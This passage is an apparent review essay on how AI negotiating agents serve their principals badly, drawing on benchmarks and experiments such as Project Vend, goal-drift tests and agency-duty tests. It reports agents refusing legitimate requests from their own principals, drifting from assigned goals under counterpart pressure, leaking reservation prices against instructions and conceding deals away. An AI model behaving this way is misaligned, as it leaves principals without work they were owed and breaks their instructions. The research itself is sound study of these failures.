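Suppose a developer trains the camera-selling agent on 1,000 negotiations and rewards it with the owner's surplus. The dealer always offers $400, and every other buyer is willing to pay more than that. Near the end of each negotiation, the buyer makes a final offer, always above $400. Two rules would fit the training equally well:

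- accept the final offer
- accept the final offer if it is above $400.

Both rules earn the same reward in all 1,000 cases. But when a later buyer's final offer is $380, an agent that learned the shorter rule sells the camera and costs its owner $20. The agent's prompt may have included the right limit, but nothing in training required the agent to use it.

The analogy explains false agreements better than it explains weak prices. If the agent sometimes sells for $460 and sometimes for $550 in training, a surplus reward is always higher for the $550 sale, so the agent has a reason to learn to hold out. "Close" and "close well" become hard to tell apart only if prices barely vary, for example because every practice buyer pays between $455 and $465. Even a correct reward then adds almost nothing for better bargaining, and the agent may learn little beyond how to close a deal.

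Some real training environments come close to the example. Tabacof and Joglekar's penalty made walking away the wrong choice in all of their training negotiations. In the multi-buyer study, one of the three buyers could always pay at least the list price, which was always above the seller's cost. The seller did learn to refuse individual buyers, such as one who could pay only $17.64 for a stroller accessory that had cost the seller $18.75. But in training it never faced a market in which nobody could afford its product, and it needed a heavy penalty to learn not to sell below cost. The reward in the single-seller study also covers negotiations with an empty bargaining zone, in which any deal scores below zero and quitting scores zero.

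A few training negotiations in which no deal is possible might be enough to teach an agent when to refuse, just as moving the coin in a few levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. But the CoinRun agent had no instructions, while a language model can be told to refuse anything below $400 and has learned from other tasks to follow instructions.

### A shop that was told to make a profit

In Anthropic's vending experiment, an agent with a clear instruction gave money away, and it is hard to say which kind of training was responsible. *Project Vend* describes how Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. Its prompt included the task to "generate profits" and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its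 balance fell below zero.

Claudius's shop lost money. Customers talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, and it let other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without checking the cost. When an employee pointed out that nearly all of its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius praised the point and announced that it would drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

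An agent that aimed only to close sales would have behaved somewhat differently. Claudius lowered prices that customers had already accepted, which doesn't produce another sale and looks more like an attempt to please them. It also failed to take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. That sale would have been easy and profitable, so missing it looks like bad management.

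Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. The customers were in the position users normally occupy, so Claude could have deferred to them without extending that habit to a new kind of person. But Anthropic also attributed many of the mistakes to inadequate tools and prompts.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports several changes. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced the older model. Claudius got software for tracking customers, better information about what each item had cost, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering. New instructions required it to research costs and delivery times before answering a request. Another agent, Seymour Cash, became its chief executive and set sales targets, and a third agent designed merchandise. None of the models received special training to run a shop.

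The business improved, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. After Seymour Cash became chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some of the generosity took another form. The chief executive refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic considered the required procedures among the most useful changes and thought the chief executive might even have been a hindrance. Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as the agent it supervised, and the two shared many weaknesses.

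Anthropic again suspected that training the models to be helpful was a cause, saying that they had made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. But better information about costs, stricter procedures and stronger prompts reduced the losses without any training to change what the model tended to pursue, so some of the early losses probably came from the model not knowing what a sale would cost. Newer models and customers who had grown tired of asking for discounts may also have helped. Since the changes overlapped, the results don't show how much each one contributed.

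Missing information can't explain everything, because Claudius went back to offering discounts after a customer explained the problem and Claudius agreed. Preference training is a plausible cause, but so is imitation. People who work in shops are usually polite to customers, and Claude learned from a great deal of human writing before anyone trained it to be helpful. Separating the two explanations would require running the same shop with models that had the same early training but different preference training, which Anthropic did not do.

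## What happens to the goal over many turns?

Claudius, the shop agent, had one standing instruction to make a profit, while its customers kept asking for lower prices. Any agent that bargains over many messages is in a similar position.

A language model normally produces each reply from the whole conversation so far, so it still reads the original instruction on later turns, but the instruction becomes a smaller share of the text. A 200-word instruction is all the agent has at the start, and about 9% of the text after 20 messages of 100 words each. The rest comes from the counterpart, who wants a better price, and from the agent itself.

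A long negotiation also splits one large decision into many small ones. An agent choosing once between selling at $448 and holding out for more would have to compare the two. Over ten turns, it faces a series of easier questions, such as whether another $30 is worth risking the sale, and "no" can seem sensible every time. Ending the talks may also look like leaving a job unfinished, because most tasks people give language models end with something delivered.

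### Four small concessions

Suppose the camera agent opens at $600, the most the buyer would pay, and must not go below $400. Each time the buyer objects, the agent lowers its price by 30% of the gap between that price and $400.

| Concession | New asking price | Amount given up | Share of the $200 surplus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $540.00 | $60.00 | 70% |
| 2 | $498.00 | $42.00 | 49% |
| 3 | $468.60 | $29.40 | 34% |
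| 4 | $448.02 | $20.58 | 24% |

If the buyer accepts after the fourth concession, about 76% of the possible surplus is gone. The agent never breaks its limit, because its price after n concessions is 400 + 200 × 0.7ⁿ, which is always above $400. Each concession gives up the same share of the remaining surplus, 30%, but the dollar amounts shrink, so someone reading the messages might think the agent was getting firmer.

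The same rule works well against a buyer that also makes concessions. If the buyer starts at $400 and moves 30% of the remaining distance to its $600 limit each time, it offers $460 and then $502. The agent is asking $498 by then, so they settle at about $500. The agent loses most of the surplus only when it keeps making concessions to a buyer that makes none.

A firmer agent that gives up 10% each time would still be asking $531.22 after four concessions. But it would reach about $451 after 13, so a patient buyer could get nearly the same price by objecting more often.

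### How people and models concede

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal et al., 2025) compared the concessions people and language models made when negotiating the sale of a house. The asking price was $240,000, the seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000. The human results came from an earlier experiment. Four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 each negotiated 100 times against copies of itself. These models are far behind the best current ones.

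The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers and located the stretch in which the offers changed fastest. From this they calculated an index of rigidity:

rigidity = 1 − (length of the fast stretch / number of rounds)

A negotiator who keeps the same offer and then concedes in a short burst scores close to 1, while one who concedes steadily scores close to 0. The results below are for negotiations in ordinary language.

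| Negotiator | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.64 | 0.72 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.008 | 0.58 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.61 | $228,500 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.74 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.56 | $226,300 |

Shah and colleagues interpret the GPT-4.1-mini buyer's score of 0.008 as a sign of over-compliance. The prices don't support that, because this buyer typically paid the seller's minimum and so took the entire bargaining zone. GPT-4o-mini's seller scored as slightly more rigid than the human sellers but typically ended up with no surplus. The index describes when a negotiator concedes, so a seller can score as rigid and still give away everything in one short burst.

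Early disclosure probably explains more of the sellers' losses. Sellers run by three of the models often revealed their reservation price early, although their instructions forbade it. A buyer who knows that the seller will take $225,000 has little reason to offer more. In the camera example, this would be like the seller dropping from $600 to $400 in one message.

The instructions may also have contributed to the low prices. The buyer prompts printed in the paper, from a related set of runs, name $225,000 as the target price. In those runs, the researchers varied each side's outside option and time pressure across six scenarios. When the prompts also described the house and recent sales nearby, GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six, whether the seller's position was strong or weak. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 in four of the six, which gave everything to the seller.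 Bargaining power had little effect on the prices either model reached, but the two models favoured different sides.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) examines what larger models get in return for their concessions. The researchers had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date and warranty, and read the reasoning the model wrote before each offer. Whenever an agent moved towards something it believed the other side wanted, they checked whether the same offer also improved the terms that mattered most to the agent. On average, the gain on those terms was close to zero or negative.

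Sellers were more accommodating than buyers. The final price differed by at most about $1,000 between deals where the seller gave up its preferred car model or interior and deals where the buyer did. Sellers did worse when they knew the buyer's priorities. On a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal contract, the seller's average fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719.

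The informed sellers repeatedly made concessions and got nothing in return, which resembles the camera agent's mistake. But they also failed to reach a deal more often, in 22% of negotiations instead of 13%, and an agent whose goal was to close at any price should have failed less often.

### A counterpart that pushes

Real counterparts flatter, threaten to leave and invent deadlines. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested agents against language models that played such people. They distinguish six types of failure and illustrate most of them with the sale of a used car.

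| Failure | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Reveals a fact it should withhold | Tells the buyer that the seller's minimum is $12,000 |
| Capitulation | Abandons its principal's position under pressure | Accepts $11,500 because the buyer threatens to leave |
| Posture | Signals weakness without revealing a specific fact | Remarks that the seller seems motivated |
| Authoring | Puts a leak or concession in a document | Mentions the minimum in the advertisement |
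| Moderation | Mishandles someone else's confidential information | Names the other witnesses to an incident |
| Sanity | Refuses a reasonable request from its own principal | Won't summarise the seller's own notes |

One failure can lead to the next. In one example, the seller is asking $15,000 for a car, and the buyer asks for the lowest price she would take. The agent leaks her minimum, $12,000. The buyer then offers $11,500 in cash and claims to have two other cars to see that afternoon. In its next reply, the agent capitulates, accepting the offer subject to checking with the seller, and weakens her position by adding that she is keen to finish.

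Li and Shi ran 13 models through 36 scenarios under three different prompts and repeated the test five times. A second language model judged whether the agent had failed its principal. Nine models failed in less than 20% of cases, while GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, GPT-5-mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%.

The three worst models were mostly too guarded. They refused or neglected a legitimate request in 67% of their conversations and leaked information in only 3%. The nine best models refused or neglected a legitimate request in 14% and leaked information in 12%. On 24 new scenarios, the best models leaked information in 18% of conversations and revealed a private limit, such as a reservation price, in 9%. Even good models therefore give away information that a buyer could use, but the highest failure rates here come from agents that do too little for their principals.

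These rates are for whole conversations, so they don't show whether an agent weakens as the pressure continues. The scenarios also cover much more than price negotiations. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills and handle disputes for customers.

### Does the goal drift?

*Goal drift* is a gradual departure from the assigned goal during a long task. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in a simulated investment fund. They prompted the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, then showed it news articles and emails in favour of the other goal. The drift score, from 0 to 1, compared the agent's spending on stocks that fit its assigned goal with the same spending in a run without this pressure.

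With a plain instruction to maximise profits, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every model. In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue the opposite goal and then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly, even after 64 steps, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16.

The researchers then tested two possible causes. First, they replaced the opening phase with filler of the same length. The agents mostly drifted much less, so distance from the instruction was not the main problem. Next, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with meaningless text. The more of these replies an agent had in its history, the worse it did afterwards, as if it were copying them. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant,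 so Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

Newer models resist the original pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, none drifted noticeably over 30 steps. But many continued the drift when given a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the trading tests. Several others identified the right goal but didn't fully follow it. For example, they put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held.

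These results apply only partly to bargaining. An agent that takes over a negotiation from a weaker one, or reads its own earlier concessions, could copy that behavior. But a trading agent in these tests could always tell which stocks suited its goal, while a good negotiator sometimes has to concede. A seller that drops from $600 to $540 may have learned that the buyer can't pay $600. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no standard way to tell acceptable adaptation from drift.

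Drift can also depend on what training has taught a model to favour. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow in all of them. When the rule put efficiency ahead of security and comments in the code argued for security, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking the rule to always breaking it by the ninth task. It drifted much less when the rule favoured security and the comments argued for efficiency. If training has made a model accommodating, it might drift in the same way from an instruction to hold firm as a counterpart keeps making requests. This is an analogy, because the researchers tested only conflicts involving security or privacy.

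### Instructions that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) measured how well models complete tasks, such as writing code or solving a math problem, when the instructions arrive one piece at a time. Across 15 models and six tasks, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models got the original instructions all at once. When the models got all the pieces in a single message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions over several turns caused most of the loss.

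The models tended to guess the missing details, answer too early and then rely on their own wrong answers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models misread what the user wants but have not lost any ability.

Either way, the 39% is not an estimate of how much a negotiator's goal fades, because the camera agent has its complete instruction from the start. The study is more relevant to what the agent learns in pieces about the buyer, such as how much the buyer can pay. An agent that decides too early that the buyer won't go above $470 may stick to that guess after the buyer has shown more interest. The study also applies when a principal adds instructions during the talks.

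### Three explanations and one test

An agent that starts at $600 and ends near $448 may have done so for different reasons:

- The conversation has replaced its goal, and it now aims to close the deal.
- It still has the original goal, but the instruction has less and less influence on its replies.
- The goal never changed, and the agent concedes by habit whenever the other side objects.

The final price isn't enough to tell whether an agent concedes out of habit or because its instruction is losing influence. The agent in the example gives up a steady 30% of what is left, which fits a habit. Another agent might give up 10%, then 20%, 35% and 49% as its instruction loses influence. It would finish at $447.74, only 28 cents lower.

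Repeating the instruction halfway through should have a different effect in each case.

| Explanation | Before the reminder | After the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Goal replaced | The agent describes its task as reaching a deal | It either takes up the original goal again or carries on as before |
| Goal loses influence | It states the right goal but makes proportionally larger concessions | It becomes firmer at once, then gradually softens again |
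| Habit | It states the right goal and concedes at a steady rate from the start | It concedes at the same rate |

Suppose the reminder after the second concession fully restores the instruction's influence. The agent on which the instruction was losing influence would give up 10% and 20% again instead of 35% and 49%, and finish at $503.68. The agent with the habit would still finish at $448.02.

A reminder might also make an agent tougher because it suggests that the principal is unhappy. Researchers could check for this by comparing the result with a run that gives the instruction twice at the start. None of the studies above tried a reminder in a price negotiation.

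In the closest test, reported in *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had three small or mid-sized open models play customers with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight. They measured how far each model's word choices departed from those of GPT-4.1 with the same goal. The gap stayed within a fairly narrow range and did not keep growing. Reminders at the fourth and seventh turns reduced it by 6% to 12% on average, and a language model's ratings of how well the customers kept to their goals rose by 16% to 27%. In some cases, the gap widened again after a reminder. This renewed widening is consistent with an instruction losing influence, though the customers were not haggling.

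Laban and Hayashi also tested whether repeating the instruction helped. GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received the complete instruction at once and 59.1 when it received it in pieces. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn raised the lower score to 65.3, and giving a full recap at the end instead raised it to 76.6. Repetition only partly undid the effect of the earlier conversation.

There is some evidence that older models replace their assigned goal with another. When Arike and colleagues asked agents at the end of their hardest test what goal they were pursuing, GPT-4o mini named something other than its assigned goal in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. But an agent could be inferring its goal from its own recent actions, so the goal it names may be a result of the drift rather than its cause.

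Habit is probably the better explanation for current models, at least when their instructions are clear. They keep to a goal for 30 steps under pressure, yet often continue a bad pattern already in the history. Menon and colleagues rewrote the original instruction after 15 steps, changing the goal from profit to lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before acting did much better.

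A habit of conceding could come from training or from copying earlier concessions in the same conversation. Researchers could test this by giving a fresh copy of the agent the instruction and the latest offers without the rest of the messages. If it also gives up 30% at a time, the earlier messages didn't cause the habit.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that a model's earlier replies have a small effect, on average, on its later ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that errors in a model's replies can spread to later ones, and that replacing the model's replies with one-sentence summaries often did no harm. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the earlier replies in 2,973 conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also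 changed one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and 63.7% of these had at least one reply whose removal improved the result. They tried about six changes in each conversation, so chance probably explains some of the improvements.

Editing the history would help a negotiator less than it helps a model solving a sum, because the buyer will remember a $498 offer even if the agent no longer has a record of it.

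## How often do current agents close deals that serve their principals badly?

Several recent tests compare the terms an agent accepted with what its principal could have had. In most of them, when both agents could gain from a deal, they nearly always reached one. The principal's gain varied widely, even between tests of the same model.

### Finished tasks and poor terms

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (May 2026) has two tasks. In one, an agent buys a product from a seller whose first price is always above the buyer's limit. In the other, an agent manages someone's calendar for a day and receives a meeting request for a time when that person is busy. The agent has a score for every time slot, based on the person's preferences. The other side's scores are the reverse, so the best slot for one is the worst for the other. At least three slots are free for both.

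Microsoft scores the result by *outcome optimality*, the share of the available value that goes to the principal, which in a purchase is the share of the surplus. A second score, *due diligence*, is the share of the agent's decisions that match those of a simple rule-based advocate. The advocate gathers the relevant information, opens with its principal's favourite option and concedes only when nothing better is left. This score is meant to identify agents that accept an offer without checking anything and get a good result by luck.

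GPT-4.1, from 2025, and three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each negotiated against a copy of Gemini 3 Flash. All four finished nearly every task, but as buyers they scored at or near zero, meaning they paid almost everything they were allowed to pay. They did better on the calendar tasks but still averaged below 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash did best there, with at least 0.5 on both scores in 90% of tasks.

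GPT-4.1 scored below 0.5 on both outcome and diligence in 95% of its purchases. In roughly 90% of their purchases, the three newer models were diligent but still got a poor price, so they weren't just taking the first offer. An agent can evidently follow the rule-based advocate most of the time and still pay close to its limit, which suggests the rule sets a low standard for haggling.

A different version of the prompt told the agents to consult every available source and press for the best outcome for their user. It raised GPT-5.4's average by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in purchases but barely helped GPT-4.1. A gain of 0.12 is worth $24 in a bargaining zone $200 wide, like the one for the camera.

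These models don't always bargain so badly. In the single-seller study, GPT-5.4 took 43.8% of the bargaining zone. One possible reason for the gap is that Microsoft's seller always opens above the buyer's limit, so the first price the buyer is allowed to accept may look like a success.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found signs of the same thing when they varied the buyer's budget. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1, bargained over cars, electronics and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price, and the buyer was always told to get the lowest price it could. Buyers with large budgets tended to accept as soon as the price fell within the budget. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the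 highest budget than with the lowest.

Part of that gap follows from the budgets themselves, since a buyer with $450 needs at least 10% off to buy a $500 camera, while a buyer with $600 needs no discount. But this doesn't explain why GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen2.5 models sometimes paid more than the retail price when they had large budgets. Often the seller asked for the buyer's budget early on, the buyer revealed it, and the seller then raised its price towards that figure.

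An agent can also serve its principal badly by ignoring other sellers. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents ordered meals or home repairs for customers and received proposals from several businesses. They chose the first proposal to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* blog post reports rates of 100% for GPT-4o, 93.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 86.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

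These rates don't measure how much the customers lost, because taking the first proposal does no harm if the later ones are no better. When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that suited its customer best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. But as the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents with long lists contact more unsuitable businesses, which makes a poor proposal more likely to arrive early.

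### Contracts that lose money

*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the supply-chain study, requires the agent to work out its limit for itself. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity q and a total payment T. Only the buyer knows whether demand D will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40).

seller's profit = T − 30q

buyer's expected profit = 60 × E[min(D, q)] − T

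E[min(D, q)] is the number of units the buyer can expect to sell, which is lower than the order q because demand D may fall short of it. Both sides get zero if they don't agree, and both were instructed in their prompts to refuse any contract with a negative profit.

Suppose demand is low and the two sides are discussing 40 units. Demand has a standard deviation of 10 units, so the buyer can expect to sell about 36 and take in about $2,161. A buyer that assumes all 40 will sell would expect $2,400 and might agree to pay $2,300, which would cost its principal a loss of about $139.

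Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated 240 times with a copy of themselves. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time.

| Group | Models | Agreement rate | Contracts with an expected loss for one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| Older baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 19.2% |

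Most of the bad contracts came from the two models that don't reason before they answer. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 79% of the bad contracts, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. These contracts look more like the result of poor arithmetic than of eagerness to close, although an agent that ignored its instructions would have produced the same ones.

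A profitable contract was always available in these negotiations, so none of the bad contracts was a false agreement. Zhu and colleagues did test an empty bargaining zone, setting the buyer's budget 20% below the seller's cost so that no price suited both sides. Qwen2.5-7B, the worst seller, sold below cost at a rate of almost 18.5%. o4-mini also occasionally sold at a loss, though it never did with any other budget.

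| Model | Purchases over budget | Sales below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These rates cover all five budgets, but buyers overspent only when the budget was below the retail price.

### Who gets the profit

In the supply-chain study, the three flagship models accepted no losing contracts when each negotiated with itself, but they divided the profit very differently. The buyer's average share was 37.9% with GPT-5.2, 53.9% with Gemini 3 Pro and 91.4% with Qwen3-Max. When the models negotiated with one another, all 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement. As a seller, Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the surplus, but it accepted a losing contract in just 3 of its 480 sales. A company that checked only its deal rate and losses would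 not have noticed the poor terms.

In the study's theoretical benchmark, the more patient side gets most of the surplus. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer got 40.2% instead of the benchmark's 13% or so. When the buyer was more patient, it got 70.9% instead of about 91%. Agents therefore benefited from a stronger bargaining position, but much less than the theory predicts.

The principal sets that patience in the prompt as a discount factor, which both agents see and which need not match what the principal really loses by waiting. For sellers whose principals lose little by waiting (a true factor of 0.9), the true number worked best on average with all nine models. As buyers, five of the nine did better when the prompt understated their principals' patience. With a factor of 0.7, GPT-4o-mini gained $278 per negotiation and GPT-5-mini gained $234. These gains are probably a little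 too high, because the researchers picked the best of three settings after seeing the results.

The study calls patience the strongest influence on how the surplus is divided, accounting for 90% of the variation that its analysis explains. But the analysis explains only about 15% of the total variation, so patience accounts for about 14% of the total. The analysis also omits the model's provider, which clearly matters a lot.

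Principals can also have the agents exchange only numbers, with no conversation. This raised GPT-5-mini's share of the surplus as a buyer from 41.9% to 51.3%, but it shifted surplus towards the seller with Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. Five of the nine models showed no clear change. A principal would have to test its own model to know which side, if either, the restriction favours.

### Keeping the limit and breaking other duties

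A human agent who gets a decent price can still fail the client by revealing a secret or signing without permission. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test based on five duties that American agency law places on people who act for others.

| Duty | What the agent has to do in the test |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | Refuse terms worse than the principal's current limit |
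| Obedience | Ask first where the principal has reserved the decision |
| Confidentiality | Keep the principal's limit, weaknesses and sensitive facts from the counterpart |
| Candour | Report the counterpart's offers to the principal accurately |
| Diligence | Take the matter higher when an institution refuses to move |

The main measure, *faithful success*, requires the right outcome and no breach of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. The right outcome is an agreement within the principal's instructions if one is possible, and no agreement otherwise. In 10% of the scenarios no acceptable agreement exists, so an agent that always closes a deal fails those scenarios.

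Liu tested 17 models with downloadable weights, released in 2025 and 2026, on 1,435 scenarios, including refunds, medical bills and private sales. A fixed program decides the counterpart's offers, so every agent faces the same opponent. The models' faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%. A careful rule-based agent, written with some knowledge of how the scenarios were made, reached 92%. The largest model had 120 billion parameters, and all the models ran with little or no reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

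In 48% of the 13,755 agreements these models reached, the agent broke at least one of the three main duties. Agents revealed the principal's price limit in up to 80% of scenarios. Deals worse than that limit were much less common, occurring in 1% to 6% of scenarios for 15 of the 17 models.

In one dispute over an internet bill, the company offered a credit of $140. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best model in the test, asked for $165 but revealed its client's limit by adding that the client would file a complaint unless they agreed on $145 or more. The company paid exactly $145. When Liu edited the careful agent's messages to include a sentence revealing its client's limit, the agent's average share of the achievable surplus fell from 0.70 to zero. Liu programmed the counterpart to offer a revealed limit and then hold to it, so real counterparts may take less advantage.

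Gemma-4-26B-A4B and the careful agent both closed 82% of their deals, but Gemma's surplus was 0.32, less than half the careful agent's 0.70. The other 16 models all closed fewer deals than the careful agent, so most models were not closing too readily on this test. Models that closed more deals also tended to score higher on faithful success (a rank correlation of 0.90). The deal rate was therefore a fair guide to which model was better, though it couldn't identify a bad agreement.

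### Value that neither side gets

When a deal has several terms, agents can also waste value that their principals could have shared. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate job offers and supply contracts with five issues, each with five possible settings. Each agent had a private table of the points it would get for each setting. Both sides wanted the same result on one issue, such as an early start date for an employer and a candidate. Other issues mattered more to one side than to the other, so the agents could trade concessions.

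The researchers scored all 3,125 possible packages, so they knew exactly how good each deal was. A deal is *efficient* if no other package would be better for one side without being worse for the other. Agreement was reached by 96.2% of the 160 pairs, which were drawn from two unnamed model families. The table compares their deals with a package drawn at random from those that both sides would accept.

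| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Missed the best setting on the shared issue | 76.6% | 75.2% |

Only the difference in joint value is larger than chance would explain. The random packages have one advantage, because choosing them requires knowing both sides' limits, which the agents had to discover.

The joint value a deal loses doesn't measure how well it served each principal. Suppose the best package gives an employer and a candidate 75 points each, 150 in total. A deal worth 60 to each side and a deal worth 85 to the employer and 35 to the candidate both total 120, so each loses 20% of the possible joint value. The first leaves both principals 15 points worse off than the best package, while the second leaves the employer 10 points better off and the candidate 40 points worse off. The camera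 sale at $460 lost no joint value, yet the owner did badly.

Much of the waste probably occurs because agents fail to learn what the other side wants. When the researchers gave a model the transcript and one side's private table, it identified the other side's top priority only 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Even two agents that each tried to maximize their own points would waste value if they misjudged each other this way.

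### When agents fail to agree

Agreement is much less common with more than two parties. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), six agents negotiated over a project such as an airport. A deal had to meet the minimum requirements of at least five of them, including the developer and the project's funder. About 55 of the 720 possible packages did so. GPT-4 reached such a deal in 81% of its games with the best prompt, and GPT-3.5 did so in 20%. When the researchers raised the minimums until only 17 packages qualified, GPT-4's rate fell to 30%.

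The prompts had told these agents that any deal above their minimum was better than none, so they were trying to agree. They still often failed, because finding a package that suits five parties is hard. Making the developer greedy lowered GPT-4's success on the original game to 27%. These models are old, but in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), groups of agents that met repeatedly still agreed in only 31% to 53% of their negotiations, depending on the set-up.

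Agents can also fail to reach a deal. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but closed too few sales to earn much in total. Some weaker buyers, especially Qwen2.5-7B, kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until the 30-round limit ended the talks. Qwen2.5-7B also had the highest rates of overspending and of selling at a loss. A model that both misses deals and accepts bad ones is more likely to be a weak negotiator than one biased toward closing.

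An agent that bargains well will sometimes fail to reach a deal. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents run an online business, every model settled at least 96% of its completed negotiations with honest suppliers, but the models that got the most surplus per deal occasionally held out until the talks collapsed. A principal would probably accept that, since a few lost deals cost less than a poor price on all the others.

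### How common each failure is now

Deals worse than no deal are now mostly a problem with small or older models. The 13 recent models on TERMS-Bench reached only one false agreement between them. The risk is higher when the principal's limit changes during the talks. Liu tightened it partway through 30% of the situations, and 15% of the agreements that followed were worse than the new limit. The evidence about the best models is also more limited than the number of negotiations suggests. Microsoft's tasks, the supply-chain contracts and the packages in *Mind or Message?* always allowed a deal that suited both sides, so they could not show whether an agent would walk away when it should.

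Poor deals inside the bargaining zone are still common, and a more capable model doesn't reliably prevent them. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) lists a preference for agreement, even on terms that are bad for the principal, among the habits that models bring to negotiations. Results for Gemini 3 Flash suggest that this preference can't be the whole explanation. In some of Microsoft's purchases, the model played both sides, and the buyer got almost nothing while the seller got almost everything. A general preference for agreement should have led the seller to concede more too. In the supply-chain study, however, the buyer got 51.4% when the same model bargained with itself.

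Differences in what the buyers knew may explain part of that difference. The supply-chain buyers knew the seller's cost, so they could work out how much profit the seller would make at a given price. Microsoft's buyers knew only the most they could pay, so a price just below that limit didn't show them how much lower the seller could go.

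## How can researchers tell a wrong goal from weak bargaining?

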